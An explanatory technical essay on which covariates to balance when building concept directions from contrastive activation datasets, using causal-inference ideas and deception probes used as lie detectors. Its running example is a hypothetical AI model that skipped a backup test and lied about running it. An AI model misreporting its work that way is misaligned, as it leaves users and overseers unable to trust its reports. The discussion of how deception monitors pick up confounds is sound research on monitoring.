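# Confounders, mediators and colliders: which covariates to balance in contrastive activation datasets

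## Contrastive activation datasets and the three causal roles of a covariate

A large language model is a neural network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Researchers examine these activations to learn whether the model represents some property of a text, such as its topic, sentiment or honesty.

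Researchers usually gather one set of texts that show a concept and another set that do not, which together form a contrastive activation dataset. They run the model on both sets and compute the vector that separates the two sets of activations, called a concept direction. A monitor can score a new text by how far its activations lie along this direction, which is how some lie detectors work. In steering, a developer adds the direction to the activations while the model writes, to push the output toward the concept.

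The two sets nearly always differ in more than the concept. Deceptive answers may be longer than honest ones, sound more confident or use different words. Any such measurable property is a covariate, and balancing it means selecting, pairing, weighting or rewriting texts until it has the same distribution in both sets. Whether to balance a covariate depends on why the sets differ in it. Causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, has terms for describing these reasons.

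### The difference of means

Take an AI assistant that skipped a backup test before an upgrade, and a user who asks whether it ran the test. An honest answer is "No, I skipped it." A deceptive one is "Yes, I restored last week's copy on a spare machine on Tuesday and every file opened." Run both through a model and, at one chosen layer, average the activations over the tokens of the answer. Each answer now has a single vector, h. Do this for many questions, and the simplest concept direction is

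d = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ is the mean of h over the deceptive answers and μ₀ the mean over the honest ones. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, built deception directions this way from a model's role-play of deceptive and honest characters, and scored each new reply by projecting its activations onto d. In steering, the same subtraction goes by the name contrastive activation addition, as in *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for the technique.

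The backup answers differ in honesty. They also differ in length (four words against sixteen), in their first word, and in the amount of invented detail. To see what becomes of the length gap, suppose that activations respond to deception and to length in the simplest possible way:

h = h₀ + C·a + L·b + e

Here C is 1 for a deceptive answer and 0 for an honest one, L is the length in words, a and b are the vectors by which deception and each extra word shift the activations, h₀ is a constant, and e is everything else. Average this over each set and subtract. The constant cancels, and what remains is

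d = a + (L₁ − L₀)·b + (e₁ − e₀)

with L₁ and L₀ the mean lengths of the two sets, and e₁ and e₀ the mean remainders. If the remainder has nothing to do with deception, the last term shrinks as the sets grow. The middle term does not. Ten thousand answers with a twelve-word gap leave 12b in the direction just as surely as a hundred do. So a property enters the direction whenever its average differs between the sets and the model encodes it (b is not zero). When the model encodes length along a curve, equal means are not enough either, because two sets with the same average length but a different spread can still leave a trace.

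*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) notes that for equally weighted matched pairs, d equals the average of the differences within the pairs. Pairing therefore removes whatever the two members of a pair share, such as the subject of the question, but any difference that is consistent across pairs remains in d.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, planted such a difference. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and built equal-sized datasets in which the topics either kept their natural proportions or were skewed so that about 90% came from one cluster. They computed each concept's direction by subtracting the average of all the concept means from that concept's mean. Under the skew, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction of the planted topic (1 would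 mean that the two coincide). Its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and removing the topic component raised it to 0.583. The result is easy to interpret because the experimenters knew that the topic was not part of the concept, but someone using a dataset collected from the world does not know this in advance.

In a study by Al Zami and colleagues, four of the deceptive characters know an answer and deny knowing it. Of their six honest counterparts, three truly do not know and admit it, while three give the answer. All the replies on the deceptive side were therefore denials, compared with half on the honest side, and the direction from these roles flagged nearly every reply of the form "I do not know", true or false. For a second direction, they wrote the same denial into the model's reply after 60 questions that it could answer and 60 that nobody could. This removed the difference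 in reply wording, but a text classifier could still tell the two sides apart from the questions 95% of the time.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the same factual statement is the reply to both an honest and a dishonest instruction, so only the instruction differs.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

The algebra shows that a gap enters the direction, but deciding whether it belongs there requires a causal diagram, which records assumptions about what influences what. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, compare the model behind such a diagram to a computer program that assigns every variable a value from its direct causes and some independent noise. In a contrastive dataset, the two variables of interest are the concept label C and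 the activations H, and a covariate can be related to them in three ways.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (Adlakha and Kuo, 2023) uses the example of shoe size and reading ability. Children with bigger shoes read better because older children have bigger feet and have had more schooling. The diagram is shoe size ← age → reading. Shoe size itself doesn't affect reading, and the association disappears among children of the same age.

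Text has its own version. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) a classifier reads clinical notes to predict a diagnosis, and the hospital that a note comes from goes along with the diagnosis and also shapes how the note reads. For deception, imagine honest answers from a technical help forum and deceptive ones from transcripts of a bluffing game whose players type short lines. The source settles the label, and it settles the length too:

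label ← source → length → activations

The deceptive answers are shorter here because of their source, not because they are deceptive. Balancing length closes this path and removes an error, but it leaves open any other path from the source, such as one through vocabulary. Balancing the source itself would close all of these paths, if both sources contain both kinds of answer.

A mediator is on the causal path from a cause to its effect. Fire makes smoke, and smoke sets off the alarm. Adlakha and Kuo imagine holding the smoke constant, with a fume hood that clears the room or a fog machine that fills it. The alarm then stays silent under the fume hood and rings with the fog machine, whether or not there is a fire, and anyone who looked only at such rooms would conclude that fires do not trigger alarms. Length is a mediator in the backup lie. The lie is long because a false claim of having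 run a test needed a story to support it, so the diagram is deception → length → activations. Balancing length again weakens the association between deception and activations, but this time it removes part of deception's own effect.

The data alone may not be enough to tell a confounder from a mediator. In both a pure fork (shoe size ← age → reading) and a pure chain (fire → smoke → alarm), the two outer variables correlate, and the correlation vanishes once the middle one is held constant. The two structures differ in the direction of one arrow, which has to be determined from knowledge of how the texts arose. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) doesn't specify that direction. Its diagram connects the property under study to topic, brevity and sentiment with a double-headed arrow that represents only correlation.

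A collider has two or more causes, and it behaves in the opposite way. As Cho (2024) explains in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, observing a collider opens a path that was closed. The standard example is Berkson's paradox, in which two diseases are independent in the population and either is enough to put a person in hospital. Among hospital patients, someone without the first disease is more likely to have the second, so the two become negatively associated. By a formula in Adlakha and Kuo, if two independent causes each correlate 0.5 with a common effect, controlling for that effect gives them a regression coefficient of −1/3 on each other.

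Colliders usually get into text through selection. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, points out that a person's sex at birth is independent of the year, but both affect whether the person has a Wikipedia page, because women in earlier centuries had less access to the kind of recognition that earns one. Birth date and gender are therefore correlated within Wikipedia. When McMilin blanked out the pronoun in sentences about an unnamed person in a year between 1801 and 2001, the gender of the pronoun that BERT and RoBERTa predicted shifted with the year.

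The same thing can happen when a researcher filters a dataset. Suppose she has 400 answers, 100 for each combination of honest or deceptive and detailed or plain, so detail and deception are unrelated. She keeps only the answers that a rater finds convincing, and the rater accepts any answer that is honest or detailed. This removes the 100 plain deceptive answers. All of the remaining deceptive answers are detailed, compared with half of the honest ones, so the filter has created a gap of 50 percentage points. Matching the honest and deceptive sets on the rater's score would carry the same risk. Such filters are routine. Al Zami and colleagues, for example, had a model judge how clearly each reply played its role and kept 3,599 of 5,250 replies. That step does harm only if the judge's score depends on both the kind of role and some other property of the reply, which is possible, but we can't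 tell from the filter alone.

Whether a property is a confounder, mediator or collider depends on the analysis. *CausalNLP* (2021), a software toolkit, lists topic, sentiment, politeness and toxicity as properties that can be the treatment in one analysis and a covariate in another.

### Total effect, direct effect and the do-operator

All of this depends on the difference between observing a variable's value and setting it. Hardt and Recht illustrate this with a toy population. Half the people exercise, and they have neither excess weight nor heart disease. Each of the others has a one-in-three chance of excess weight and, independently, a one-in-three chance of heart disease. The overall probability of heart disease is 1/6. Among overweight people it is 1/3, because only people who don't exercise are overweight. If we instead set everyone to be overweight and leave the rest of the model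 unchanged, the probability of heart disease remains 1/6.

The do-operator expresses the decree formally. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines do(X = x) as removing whatever normally determines X and setting X to the constant x, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In the example, P(heart disease | overweight) = 1/3, but P(heart disease | do(overweight)) = 1/6.

With this operator the total effect of a concept on the activations is

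TE = E[H | do(C = 1)] − E[H | do(C = 0)]

where E denotes the average. In words, it is everything that changes in the activations when someone changes the concept, including what changes by way of mediators. For the backup question it means making the assistant lie while the question, the source and the situation stay put, and then letting the lie grow as long as lies of that sort grow. The difference of means estimates something else, E[H | C = 1] − E[H | C = 0], which contains no do. The two agree when no confounding path connects C and H and nobody has selected on a collider.

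The direct effect is what changes when the concept changes and named mediators stay fixed. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes two versions. The controlled direct effect sets the mediator M to one chosen value m for everybody:

CDE(m) = E[H | do(C = 1, M = m)] − E[H | do(C = 0, M = m)]

The natural direct effect holds M, case by case, at the value it would have had without the change:

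NDE = E[H(1, M(0))] − E[H(0, M(0))]

where H(1, M(0)) stands for the activations of a deceptive answer whose length is that of its honest counterpart. Pearl's illustration is a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and whose treatment works only together with aspirin. His natural direct effect is zero, since without treatment he takes no aspirin and the drug alone does nothing. His controlled direct effect at a fixed dose of aspirin is not zero. The versions coincide in linear systems, where it makes no difference at which value one holds the mediator.

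In the linear formula from before, the definitions sort the length gap into parts. Let δ be the number of words that deception itself adds, and γ the number that arrives with the source of the texts. Then

d = a + δ·b + γ·b

apart from noise. The direct effect is a, the total effect is a + δb, and γb is error. Balancing length removes both of the last two terms at once, because a balancing procedure sees a gap of δ + γ words and has no way to tell which words came from where. (This assumes that the source reaches the activations through length alone.)

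Adlakha and Kuo show both outcomes in one simulation with ten million cases. A variable X raises Y directly by 0.35 and also raises Z by 0.20, and Z in turn raises Y by 0.65. The total effect of X on Y is therefore 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.48. Regressing Y on X alone gives this total effect, while adding Z as a control reduces the estimate to the direct effect, 0.35. When the same data are used to estimate the effect of Z on Y, X is a confounder, and leaving it out gives 0.72 instead of the true 0.65.

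Statistics alone cannot determine which effect a person wants to measure. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women, but women had the higher admission rate in four of the six largest departments. If gender influences the choice of department, then department is a mediator, and comparing rates within departments comes closer to measuring a direct effect. Hardt and Recht add that this comparison does not settle whether there was discrimination, since some departments may have discouraged women from applying. Anyone computing a concept direction must also choose which effect they want, and that choice determines which covariates to balance.

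### Another use of the word "mediator"

Interpretability researchers also use "mediator" in a different sense, for a part of the model that carries an effect from its input to its output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) sorts the field by type of mediator, with neurons, attention heads, whole layers and directions in activation space as the types. Researchers measure how much of an effect a part carries by activation patching. They run the model on one input, replace one component's activation with its activation on another input, and record how much the output changes. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) writes this quantity, the natural indirect effect, in the same notation that defines direct effects above.

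The two vocabularies can meet in one study. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, begin with contrasting long responses, such as verse and prose, and use them to pick out the attention heads that mediate the concept. Line length could be a mediator in that dataset and an attention head a mediator in that model, at different places along one chain:

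concept → property of the text → activations → output

From here on, "mediator" means a property of the text, something that the concept changes before the model has computed anything.

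## How the choice of causal effect decides what to balance

Balancing a covariate in a contrastive dataset is the same operation as controlling for it in a regression. In both, the researcher compares cases with and without the treatment at equal values of the covariate, Z. Under a common textbook rule, researchers may control for any Z whose value was set before the treatment, but not for one that the treatment could have changed. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) show in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* that this rule can be wrong, because controlling for some pre-treatment variables introduces bias and controlling for some post-treatment variables is harmless.

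### The back-door criterion

Their alternative starts from a causal diagram with a treatment X and an outcome Y. A back-door path is one that begins with an arrow into X, as in X ← Z → Y, and it can carry association that X did not produce. A set of variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion if it contains nothing that X affects, directly or indirectly, and if it blocks every back-door path. In that case

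E[Y | do(X = x)] = E[ E[Y | X = x, Z] ]

The left side is the average outcome if someone set X to x. The right side needs only observed data. It takes the average outcome at each value of Z among the cases with X = x, then weights these averages by how common each value of Z is in the whole dataset.

Cinelli and colleagues apply the criterion to 18 diagrams. In each, the analyst wants the total effect of X on Y and has to decide whether to adjust for a single variable Z. U stands for an unmeasured variable.

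| Model | Position of Z | Result of controlling for Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | on a back-door path from X to Y | good: removes bias |
| 4–6 | on a back-door path from X to a mediator | good: removes bias |
| 7 | X ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y | bad: M-bias |
| 8 | a cause of Y only | neutral, may improve precision |
| 9 | a cause of X only | neutral, may reduce precision |
| 10 | a cause of X, while U affects both X and Y | bad: amplifies the existing bias |
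| 11, 12 | a mediator, or an effect of a mediator | bad: overcontrol |
| 13 | a cause of a mediator | neutral, may improve precision |
| 14, 15 | an effect of X that does not lead to Y | neutral, sometimes helpful in a selected sample |
| 16, 17 | an effect of X and also of U or Y, where U affects Y | bad: selection bias |
| 18 | an effect of Y | bad: case-control bias |

The model numbers are from the published article. The case-control diagram is Model 17 in an earlier version, *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (2019).

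### The diagrams applied to text

In a contrastive dataset, X is the concept label C and Y is the activations H. A model with fixed weights computes the same activations whenever it reads the same text, including the prompt, so C, like any other cause, can affect H only through some property of the text.

In the mixture of honest forum answers and deceptive lines from a bluffing game, length is between the source and the outcome, like Z in Model 3, and balancing it leaves the path through vocabulary open. If the source affects the label only through the writer's incentive to lie, that incentive is between the source and the label, as in Model 2, and balancing it closes every path from the source. Cinelli and colleagues generally prefer controls close to the outcome because they give more precise estimates. But text has so many paths near the outcome that a variable near the label may be the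 safer choice.

A property can be both a mediator and part of a back-door path. If high stakes tempt people to lie and also make every answer longer, then length carries part of deception's effect and part of the effect of the stakes. Balancing length blocks both, while balancing the stakes, as in Model 4, removes only the error from confounding.

Overcontrol is easy to recognize when Z is the mediator itself (Model 11) and easier to miss when Z is only an effect of the mediator (Model 12). A researcher might leave length alone on purpose and then balance the number of sentences, which depends on length. In the linear version of Model 12, where X acts only through the mediator and all variables have unit variance, controlling for Z multiplies the estimated effect by

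(1 − q²) / (1 − p²q²)

where p is the effect of X on the mediator and q the effect of the mediator on Z. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, less than a quarter of the effect remains. *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference* (2022) describes a related problem for analysts who adjust for a text that the treatment has already changed. The change may affect the overall tone, in which case there is no separate passage to cut out.

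M-bias comes from balancing a covariate that existed before anyone wrote the text. For example, a dataset might contain answers that salespeople gave to customers, along with each person's past sales. Suppose pressure from a manager leads to more lies and more sales, while product knowledge leads to more sales and more technical vocabulary, which the model encodes. If pressure and knowledge are unrelated, they create no gap in vocabulary between the honest and deceptive answers. But among people with equal sales, those under less pressure tend to know more, so balancing past sales makes the honest answers more technical than the deceptive ones. In a standardized linear model, the bias is only −0.07 if all four causal effects have strength 0.5, but −0.32 if they have strength 0.7. If past sales also affected how people write, the estimate would be biased with or without balancing, and the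 causal diagram alone would not show which bias is larger.

Model 10 shows that balancing the instruction that produced the label can increase bias. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each player in a game is told to lie, players sometimes disobey, and the dataset contains only their answers. Glib players lie more often regardless of the toss, and they also write differently. Balancing the toss means comparing liars with honest players who received the same instruction. The whole contrast then comes from disobedience, and glibness accounts for more of it than it would without balancing. In the linear model, the bias grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), where r is the effect of the toss on the label. With r = 0.9, it becomes about five times as large.

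Researchers often select on an effect while cleaning their data. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which election officials received emails from senders with Latino or non-Latino white names. The officials answered 64.8% of the emails from Latino names and 70.5% of those from white names, and the experimenters then compared how friendly the replies were. An official who would answer only one of the names can appear on only one side of that comparison. Refusals cause the same problem in a dataset that a language model writes. If the model refuses to write deceptive answers about medicine but writes honest ones, dropping the refusals leaves the deceptive set with fewer medical answers than the honest set.

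Filtering on the activations is even riskier when the filter also depends on the label. For example, a researcher might keep only the texts whose labels an existing classifier predicts correctly from their activations. This filter has the structure of Model 17, X → Z ← Y, and can produce a difference between the two sets where none existed. A filter that depends only on the activations, or on the output computed from them, has the structure of Model 18. It distorts a real effect, but Cinelli and colleagues point out that a true effect of zero stays zero.

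### Why the whole text cannot be a control

Balancing every property of the text would make the contrast zero, because identical texts produce identical activations. Usually there would also be nothing to compare, because the text determines whether the concept is present. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, describe this second problem for emails whose politeness might affect how soon a reply comes. Given the exact words, the probability that an email is polite is either 0 or 1, which violates overlap.

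*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) shows that overlap can fail well before a researcher has fixed every word. Let R be the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when predicting the label from the balanced covariates. Then at most a fraction R/α of the texts have a probability between α and 1 − α of having the label. If R is 1%, at most 10% of the texts have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and the rest have few counterparts in the other set. Researchers can check this by training a classifier on the covariates, since its true error rate on new texts is at least R.

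In one simulation with a true effect of 0.5, Neubrander and colleagues adjusted for the topics of each document, including the topics that defined the treatment. On average, 99.98% of the documents had estimated probabilities of treatment outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. When they deleted the treatment-defining words first, this fell to 1.7%, and the bias, which had been between 0.02 and 0.09 depending on the estimator, fell to about 0.01. They also tried LEACE, which erases everything in a representation that linearly predicts the treatment. LEACE restored overlap, but the bias was 0.11, the same as with no adjustment, because confounders also predict the treatment and LEACE had erased them too.

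A usable analysis therefore balances only part of the text. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) describes a trade-off between overlap and fidelity, which is how well the chosen representation of the text accounts for the outcome. A detailed representation, such as a language model's embedding, improves fidelity but reduces overlap, because it makes the two sets easier to tell apart. For activations, balancing everything except the words that define the concept gives a trivial result, because the concept direction is then just the direction of those words in their contexts.

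### Naming the effect first

Weissman (2021), in *Invalid Methods of Causal Inference in Physics Education Research*, argues that it is meaningless to call a coefficient biased without stating a causal question. In one example, which has the same structure as the Berkeley admissions figures, men benefited more than women from virtual-reality physics labs and had also played more video games. Whether to control for gaming depends on the decision being made, such as whether to offer the labs or whether to encourage students to play games beforehand.

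Experimenters can randomly assign whole texts to readers, but *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) points out that they cannot assign the properties inside a text. Research on text as a treatment distinguishes two effects of such a property. Lin and colleagues define the natural effect as the combined effect of the property and all the language that usually accompanies it. In film scripts, for example, humor tends to come with optimism. The isolated effect is the difference that remains when the rest of the language has the same distribution with and without the property. Neubrander and colleagues similarly distinguish the effect of documents that carry a label from the effect of the labeled property alone.

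Neither of these is the total effect of a concept. Recall the linear example in which a is the direct shift from deception, δb comes from the words that deception adds, and γb from the words that arrive with the source. If length is the only other property, then

- the natural effect is a + δb + γb
- the total effect is a + δb
- the isolated effect is a

These studies examine how readers respond to existing texts, so they don't need to distinguish whether a text is long because of the lie or because of the forum it came from. Finding a concept direction does require this distinction, which in turn requires a diagram of how the texts came about. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* describes a hypothetical intervention in which a writer is told to use a property or not to use it. The total effect is the effect of that instruction when the writer is free to adapt everything else. To estimate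 it, a researcher balances the common causes that precede the writing but does not balance anything the concept changes.

The choice between the total and the direct effect depends on how the direction will be used. Consider a lie detector for a company in which one department writes long reports and another writes short chat messages. Length varies there for reasons unrelated to lying, and a direction that includes it would give honest reports high scores. The researcher therefore needs the direct effect, with length held fixed. Balancing length is not enough to make the detector ignore it. In the linear example, balancing yields the direction a, but the score of a text is the dot product a·h, which still changes by a·b with every extra word. Unless a and b are perpendicular, the researcher also has to remove the component of a along b. A detector that will only read texts from the same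 process as its dataset needs good predictions rather than a causal effect, so length is useful evidence whatever its cause.

A researcher who wants to describe how a model represents lies as people tell them needs the total effect. Invented details and extra length are part of such lies, so a direction that leaves them out describes an artificial kind of lie. The researcher would balance the source, the question and the stakes, but not the length.

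For a steering vector, the choice of effect depends on the output the developer wants. Xenos and colleagues warn that steering carries any confound in the vector, such as incidental topic or writing style, into the generated text. Their method keeps the dimensions along which the target concept varies and suppresses those it shares with other concepts. Across three models and four domains, it beat every baseline in all 12 combinations, with a gain of up to 151% over the plain difference of means, which is good evidence that removing shared variation helps. But the method uses variances and has no causal diagram, so it cannot distinguish a style that came with the source from one that the concept produced. A developer who steers toward formal prose presumably wants the longer words that come with formality, which is a total effect. A developer who wants answers to become more honest without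 changing length needs a direct effect. Adding a vector to the activations is a different intervention from changing a text, so a correct estimate of either effect does not guarantee the desired output.

### What a direct effect also requires

Researchers often control for a variable on the causal path and check whether the effect disappears. *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* (2016) warns that this can give biased estimates. Cinelli and colleagues show why in a variation of Model 11, where an unmeasured U affects both the mediator Z and the outcome Y. Z is then a collider on the path X → Z ← U → Y, and controlling for it opens that path. If X affects Y only through Z, its direct effect is zero, but the estimate is −0.17 in the linear version where the path's three arrows each have strength 0.5.

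Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, illustrate this with a hypothetical trial that randomly assigns students to a civics course and records whether they later vote. Suppose an analyst compares only students with low political interest after the course. Those who took it and still have little interest come disproportionately from the poorest families, who are least likely to vote anyway. The low-interest students who did not take it are a more mixed group. The course can therefore appear to reduce voting, because controlling for interest has unbalanced family background, which the analyst may never have measured. Montgomery and colleagues found that, of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, 35 conditioned on a variable that the treatment could have affected,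 and nine conditioned on one that the same article showed had changed.

In a deception dataset, question complexity can play the same role as family background in this trial. Complicated questions get longer answers with more technical words, whether or not the answer is honest, and lying also adds length. Among answers of equal length, the honest ones therefore come more often from complicated questions. Balancing length alone removes the length gap but creates a gap in technical vocabulary. Comparing honest and deceptive answers of equal length to the same question avoids this. More generally, estimating a direct effect requires balancing every common cause of the mediator and the activations. If the concept changes one of these common causes, that cause is also a mediator, and balancing it gives a direct effect with respect to both mediators.

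The total effect does not have this requirement. In the example, complexity does not influence who lies, so it has the same distribution in both sets if we don't balance them. If a coin toss decides who lies and everyone obeys it, the total effect is not confounded, but the direct effect still can be, because length was not randomized. Activations depend on everything in the text, so there can be many common causes. Topic, genre and the writer's education, for example, could all affect both length and something else that the model encodes.

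### From a single outcome to a vector

Cinelli and colleagues state their results for an outcome that is a single number, and the studies of text as a treatment likewise measure one response per reader, such as a purchase or a helpful vote. Activations are vectors, so applying the results to them is an extension. The back-door formula is the simplest part to extend. The back-door criterion depends only on the arrows in the diagram, so if Z satisfies it for H as a whole, the formula holds for each coordinate of H, and the coordinates together give the average vector. *Causal Inference for Latent Outcomes Learned with Factor Models* (2025) defines an average treatment effect on a vector in the same way, although its outcome vector is unobserved.

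Overcontrol can make a single number too small, but in a vector it can also change the direction, as when δb is removed from a + δb. Even a small error matters if it lies along a dimension in which ordinary texts differ greatly, because that dimension can then dominate the scores. The extension to vectors also covers only the difference of means. The direction found by a classifier trained to separate the two sets generally depends on how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions correlate, so it is not an average effect, and the back-door formula does not apply to it.

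*One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) also applies causal inference to activations, but makes them the treatment and a separate response the outcome. The method takes pairs of texts that differ mainly in one concept, finds the few dimensions that account for most of the change in activations, and controls for the rest of the activation vector. Sood acknowledges that the rest of the vector may be a post-treatment variable, and limits the estimate to the particular model and dimensions. The method also includes checks that can lead a researcher to conclude that no clean set of dimensions exists. One check treats a strong correlation with changes in length as a sign of contamination. This is appropriate when estimating a direct effect with length held fixed, but when estimating a total effect, the correlation may be part of the concept's effect.

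## A numerical example in which the same length gap calls for different treatment

Suppose that the activations of a text are just three numbers, one on each of three orthogonal axes:

h = (3C, 0.1L, 3U)

As before, C is the deception label and L is the length in words, while U is the difficulty of the topic. The numbers are invented. In each dataset below, the deceptive answers are on average 30 words longer than the honest ones, and only the reason for the gap changes.

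Real models plausibly have axes of this kind. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes, which predict a property from a weighted sum of activations, to estimate how long a model's answer would be. On ordinary-language datasets, predictions from the prompt alone had 0.57 to 0.88 times the error of a constant guess. Adding a probe's direction to one model's activations made its answers longer. These results concern the length still to come, but *LARFT* (2026) concludes from similar probes that even shallow layers encode the length of the text so far. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, found rank correlations of up to 0.88 between their probes' predictions of difficulty and ratings based on human performance. None of these results show that the axes are orthogonal. If they aren't, the subtractions below still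 work, but the angles would change.

### The source sets the length

Take 1,000 answers, half from each of two sources. Answers from the first source have 150 words and 80% of them are deceptive. Answers from the second have 100 words and 20% are deceptive. The deceptive set then contains 400 long answers and 100 short ones, with a mean of 140 words, while the honest set has the reverse mixture and a mean of 110. The difference of means is

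d = (3, 0.1 × 30, 0) = (3, 3, 0)

Lying doesn't change answer length here, so the 3 on the length axis is an error. To balance the source, the researcher weights the answers so that each source makes up half of each set. Both sets then average 125 words and the direction is (3, 0, 0), which is correct. This reduces precision somewhat, since the 500 weighted answers in each set give about as much precision as 320 equally weighted ones. Balancing length would give the same result, because all answers from the same source have the same length.

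The planted-topic experiment by Xenos and colleagues is a real counterpart to this case. Their projection method reduced the direction's cosine similarity with the planted topic from 0.849 to 0.071, and the steering score rose from 0.306 to 0.543.

### Deception adds the words

Now let there be one source and let the lie itself need more words:

L = 100 + 30C + noise

The noise is unrelated to deception or difficulty. The gap is again 30 words and the raw direction is (3, 3, 0), but this time that direction is the total effect of deception. If the researcher matches deceptive and honest answers of equal length, she gets (3, 0, 0), the direct effect. The cosine between the two directions is 9 / (√18 × 3) = 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees.

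The difference matters when someone uses the direction as a lie detector. Under (3, 3, 0), deception adds 9 points to an answer's score and each word adds 0.3, so an honest 130-word answer scores the same as a deceptive 100-word answer. Under (3, 0, 0), length does not affect the score.

The shape of the length distribution cannot always distinguish this dataset from the previous one, which contained only two lengths. Suppose a writer instead picks between a 150-word format and a 100-word format, and lying raises the chance of the long format from 20% to 80%. The counts then match those in the two-source dataset, with 400 long and 100 short deceptive answers and 100 long and 400 short honest ones, and the activations are identical. Yet the total effect is (3, 3, 0) in one dataset and (3, 0, 0) in the other. No statistic computed from the labels, lengths and activations can distinguish the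 two, however many texts the researcher collects.

### Difficulty adds words too

In the third dataset, a coin toss that is independent of deception decides whether the topic is easy (U = 0) or hard (U = 1), and hard topics need longer answers:

L = 100 + 30C + 30U

The four combinations are equally common.

| | Easy topic | Hard topic |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100 words | 130 words |
| Deceptive | 130 words | 160 words |

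The mean lengths are 115 and 145 words, so the gap is still 30 words. Average difficulty is the same in both sets, so the raw direction is still (3, 3, 0) and is still the total effect.

Only at 130 words are there both honest and deceptive answers. Exact matching on length therefore discards half the dataset and pairs deceptive answers on easy topics with honest answers on hard ones:

(3, 13, 0) − (0, 13, 3) = (3, 0, −3)

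The result of matching, (3, 0, −3), is neither the total effect nor the direct effect. It is no closer in direction to the direct effect, (3, 0, 0), than the unmatched result was. The cosine is 0.71 in both cases, because matching moves the error from the length axis to the difficulty axis. A linear regression of the activations on C and L, which uses all the texts, also gives (3, 0, −3).

Testing on more matched data would not reveal the problem. An answer's score along the matched direction is 9C − 9U, so every deceptive answer in the matched dataset scores 9 and every honest one scores −9. Among all answers, however, a deceptive answer on a hard topic and an honest answer on an easy topic both score 0.

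Steering with (3, 0, −3) could also go wrong, because adding it to a model's activations pushes the model toward both deception and "easy". When Lugoloobi and Russell pushed a small mathematics model toward "easy", its output became shorter. A developer who matched on length to stop steering from lengthening answers might therefore shorten them instead.

### The size of the matching error

With a coin toss and no noise, the error is as stark as it can be. For a more realistic version, let

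L = aC + bU + noise

where U follows a standard normal distribution and the noise is independent and normal with variance s². Here a and b are numbers of words, not the vectors of the earlier formulas. The constant 100 would make no difference.

Among answers of length l, the part of the length that deception does not explain is bU + noise = l − aC. For normal variables, the expected value of U given this sum is the sum multiplied by b/(b² + s²). So

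E[U | L = l, C] = b(l − aC) / (b² + s²)

Subtracting the honest value from the deceptive one gives the difference in difficulty between the matched sets:

−ab / (b² + s²)

The length l cancels, so the difference is the same at every length. When all variables are standardized, this difference is the bias that Cinelli and colleagues derive for a mediator that is also a collider, apart from the factor for difficulty's own effect on the activations (3 in this example).

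If a, b and s are all 30 words, the matched deceptive answers are half a standard deviation easier than the honest ones, and the direction is (3, 0, −1.5). For a given s, the error is largest when b = s. It shrinks when b is much smaller, because difficulty then barely affects length and answers of equal length are about equally difficult. It also shrinks when b is much larger, because a small difference in difficulty is then enough to offset the extra words of the lie.

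Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, argue that bias from conditioning on a collider is usually small. They study M-bias, which is roughly a product of four correlations. If each is 0.3, the bias is only −0.008. They find that the bias becomes large when the variables nearly determine one another, as in the coin-toss dataset. In a deception dataset, the path through length is shorter because deception affects length directly. The bias is then a product of three effects divided by a number below 1. With each effect at 0.3, it comes to −0.03, which is still small but nearly four times as large as the M-bias.

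They also show that when the hidden causes are themselves correlated, adjusting for the collider often leaves less bias than not adjusting. The example has an equivalent. Suppose people lie more about hard topics, so that deceptive answers are k standard deviations more difficult to begin with. Matching on length changes this difference from k to

(ks² − ab) / (b² + s²)

With a, b and s at 30 words and k = 0.5, matching changes the difference from 0.5 to −0.25, which halves its magnitude and reverses its sign. With k = 1, the difference would be zero, but only because two errors cancel.

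### A judge removes some of the texts

In the last dataset, neither deception nor difficulty affects length. An independent coin toss makes each answer fluent (F = 1) or clumsy (F = 0), and fluent answers are 60 words shorter, so L = 130 − 60F. The full dataset has no length gap. A judge then keeps only answers with C + F ≥ 1, which removes the clumsy honest ones, much as the rater in the earlier example accepted only answers that were honest or detailed. Among the remaining answers, the deceptive ones have a mean fluency of 0.5 and a mean length of 100 words, while the honest ones have a mean fluency of 1 and a mean length of 70 words.

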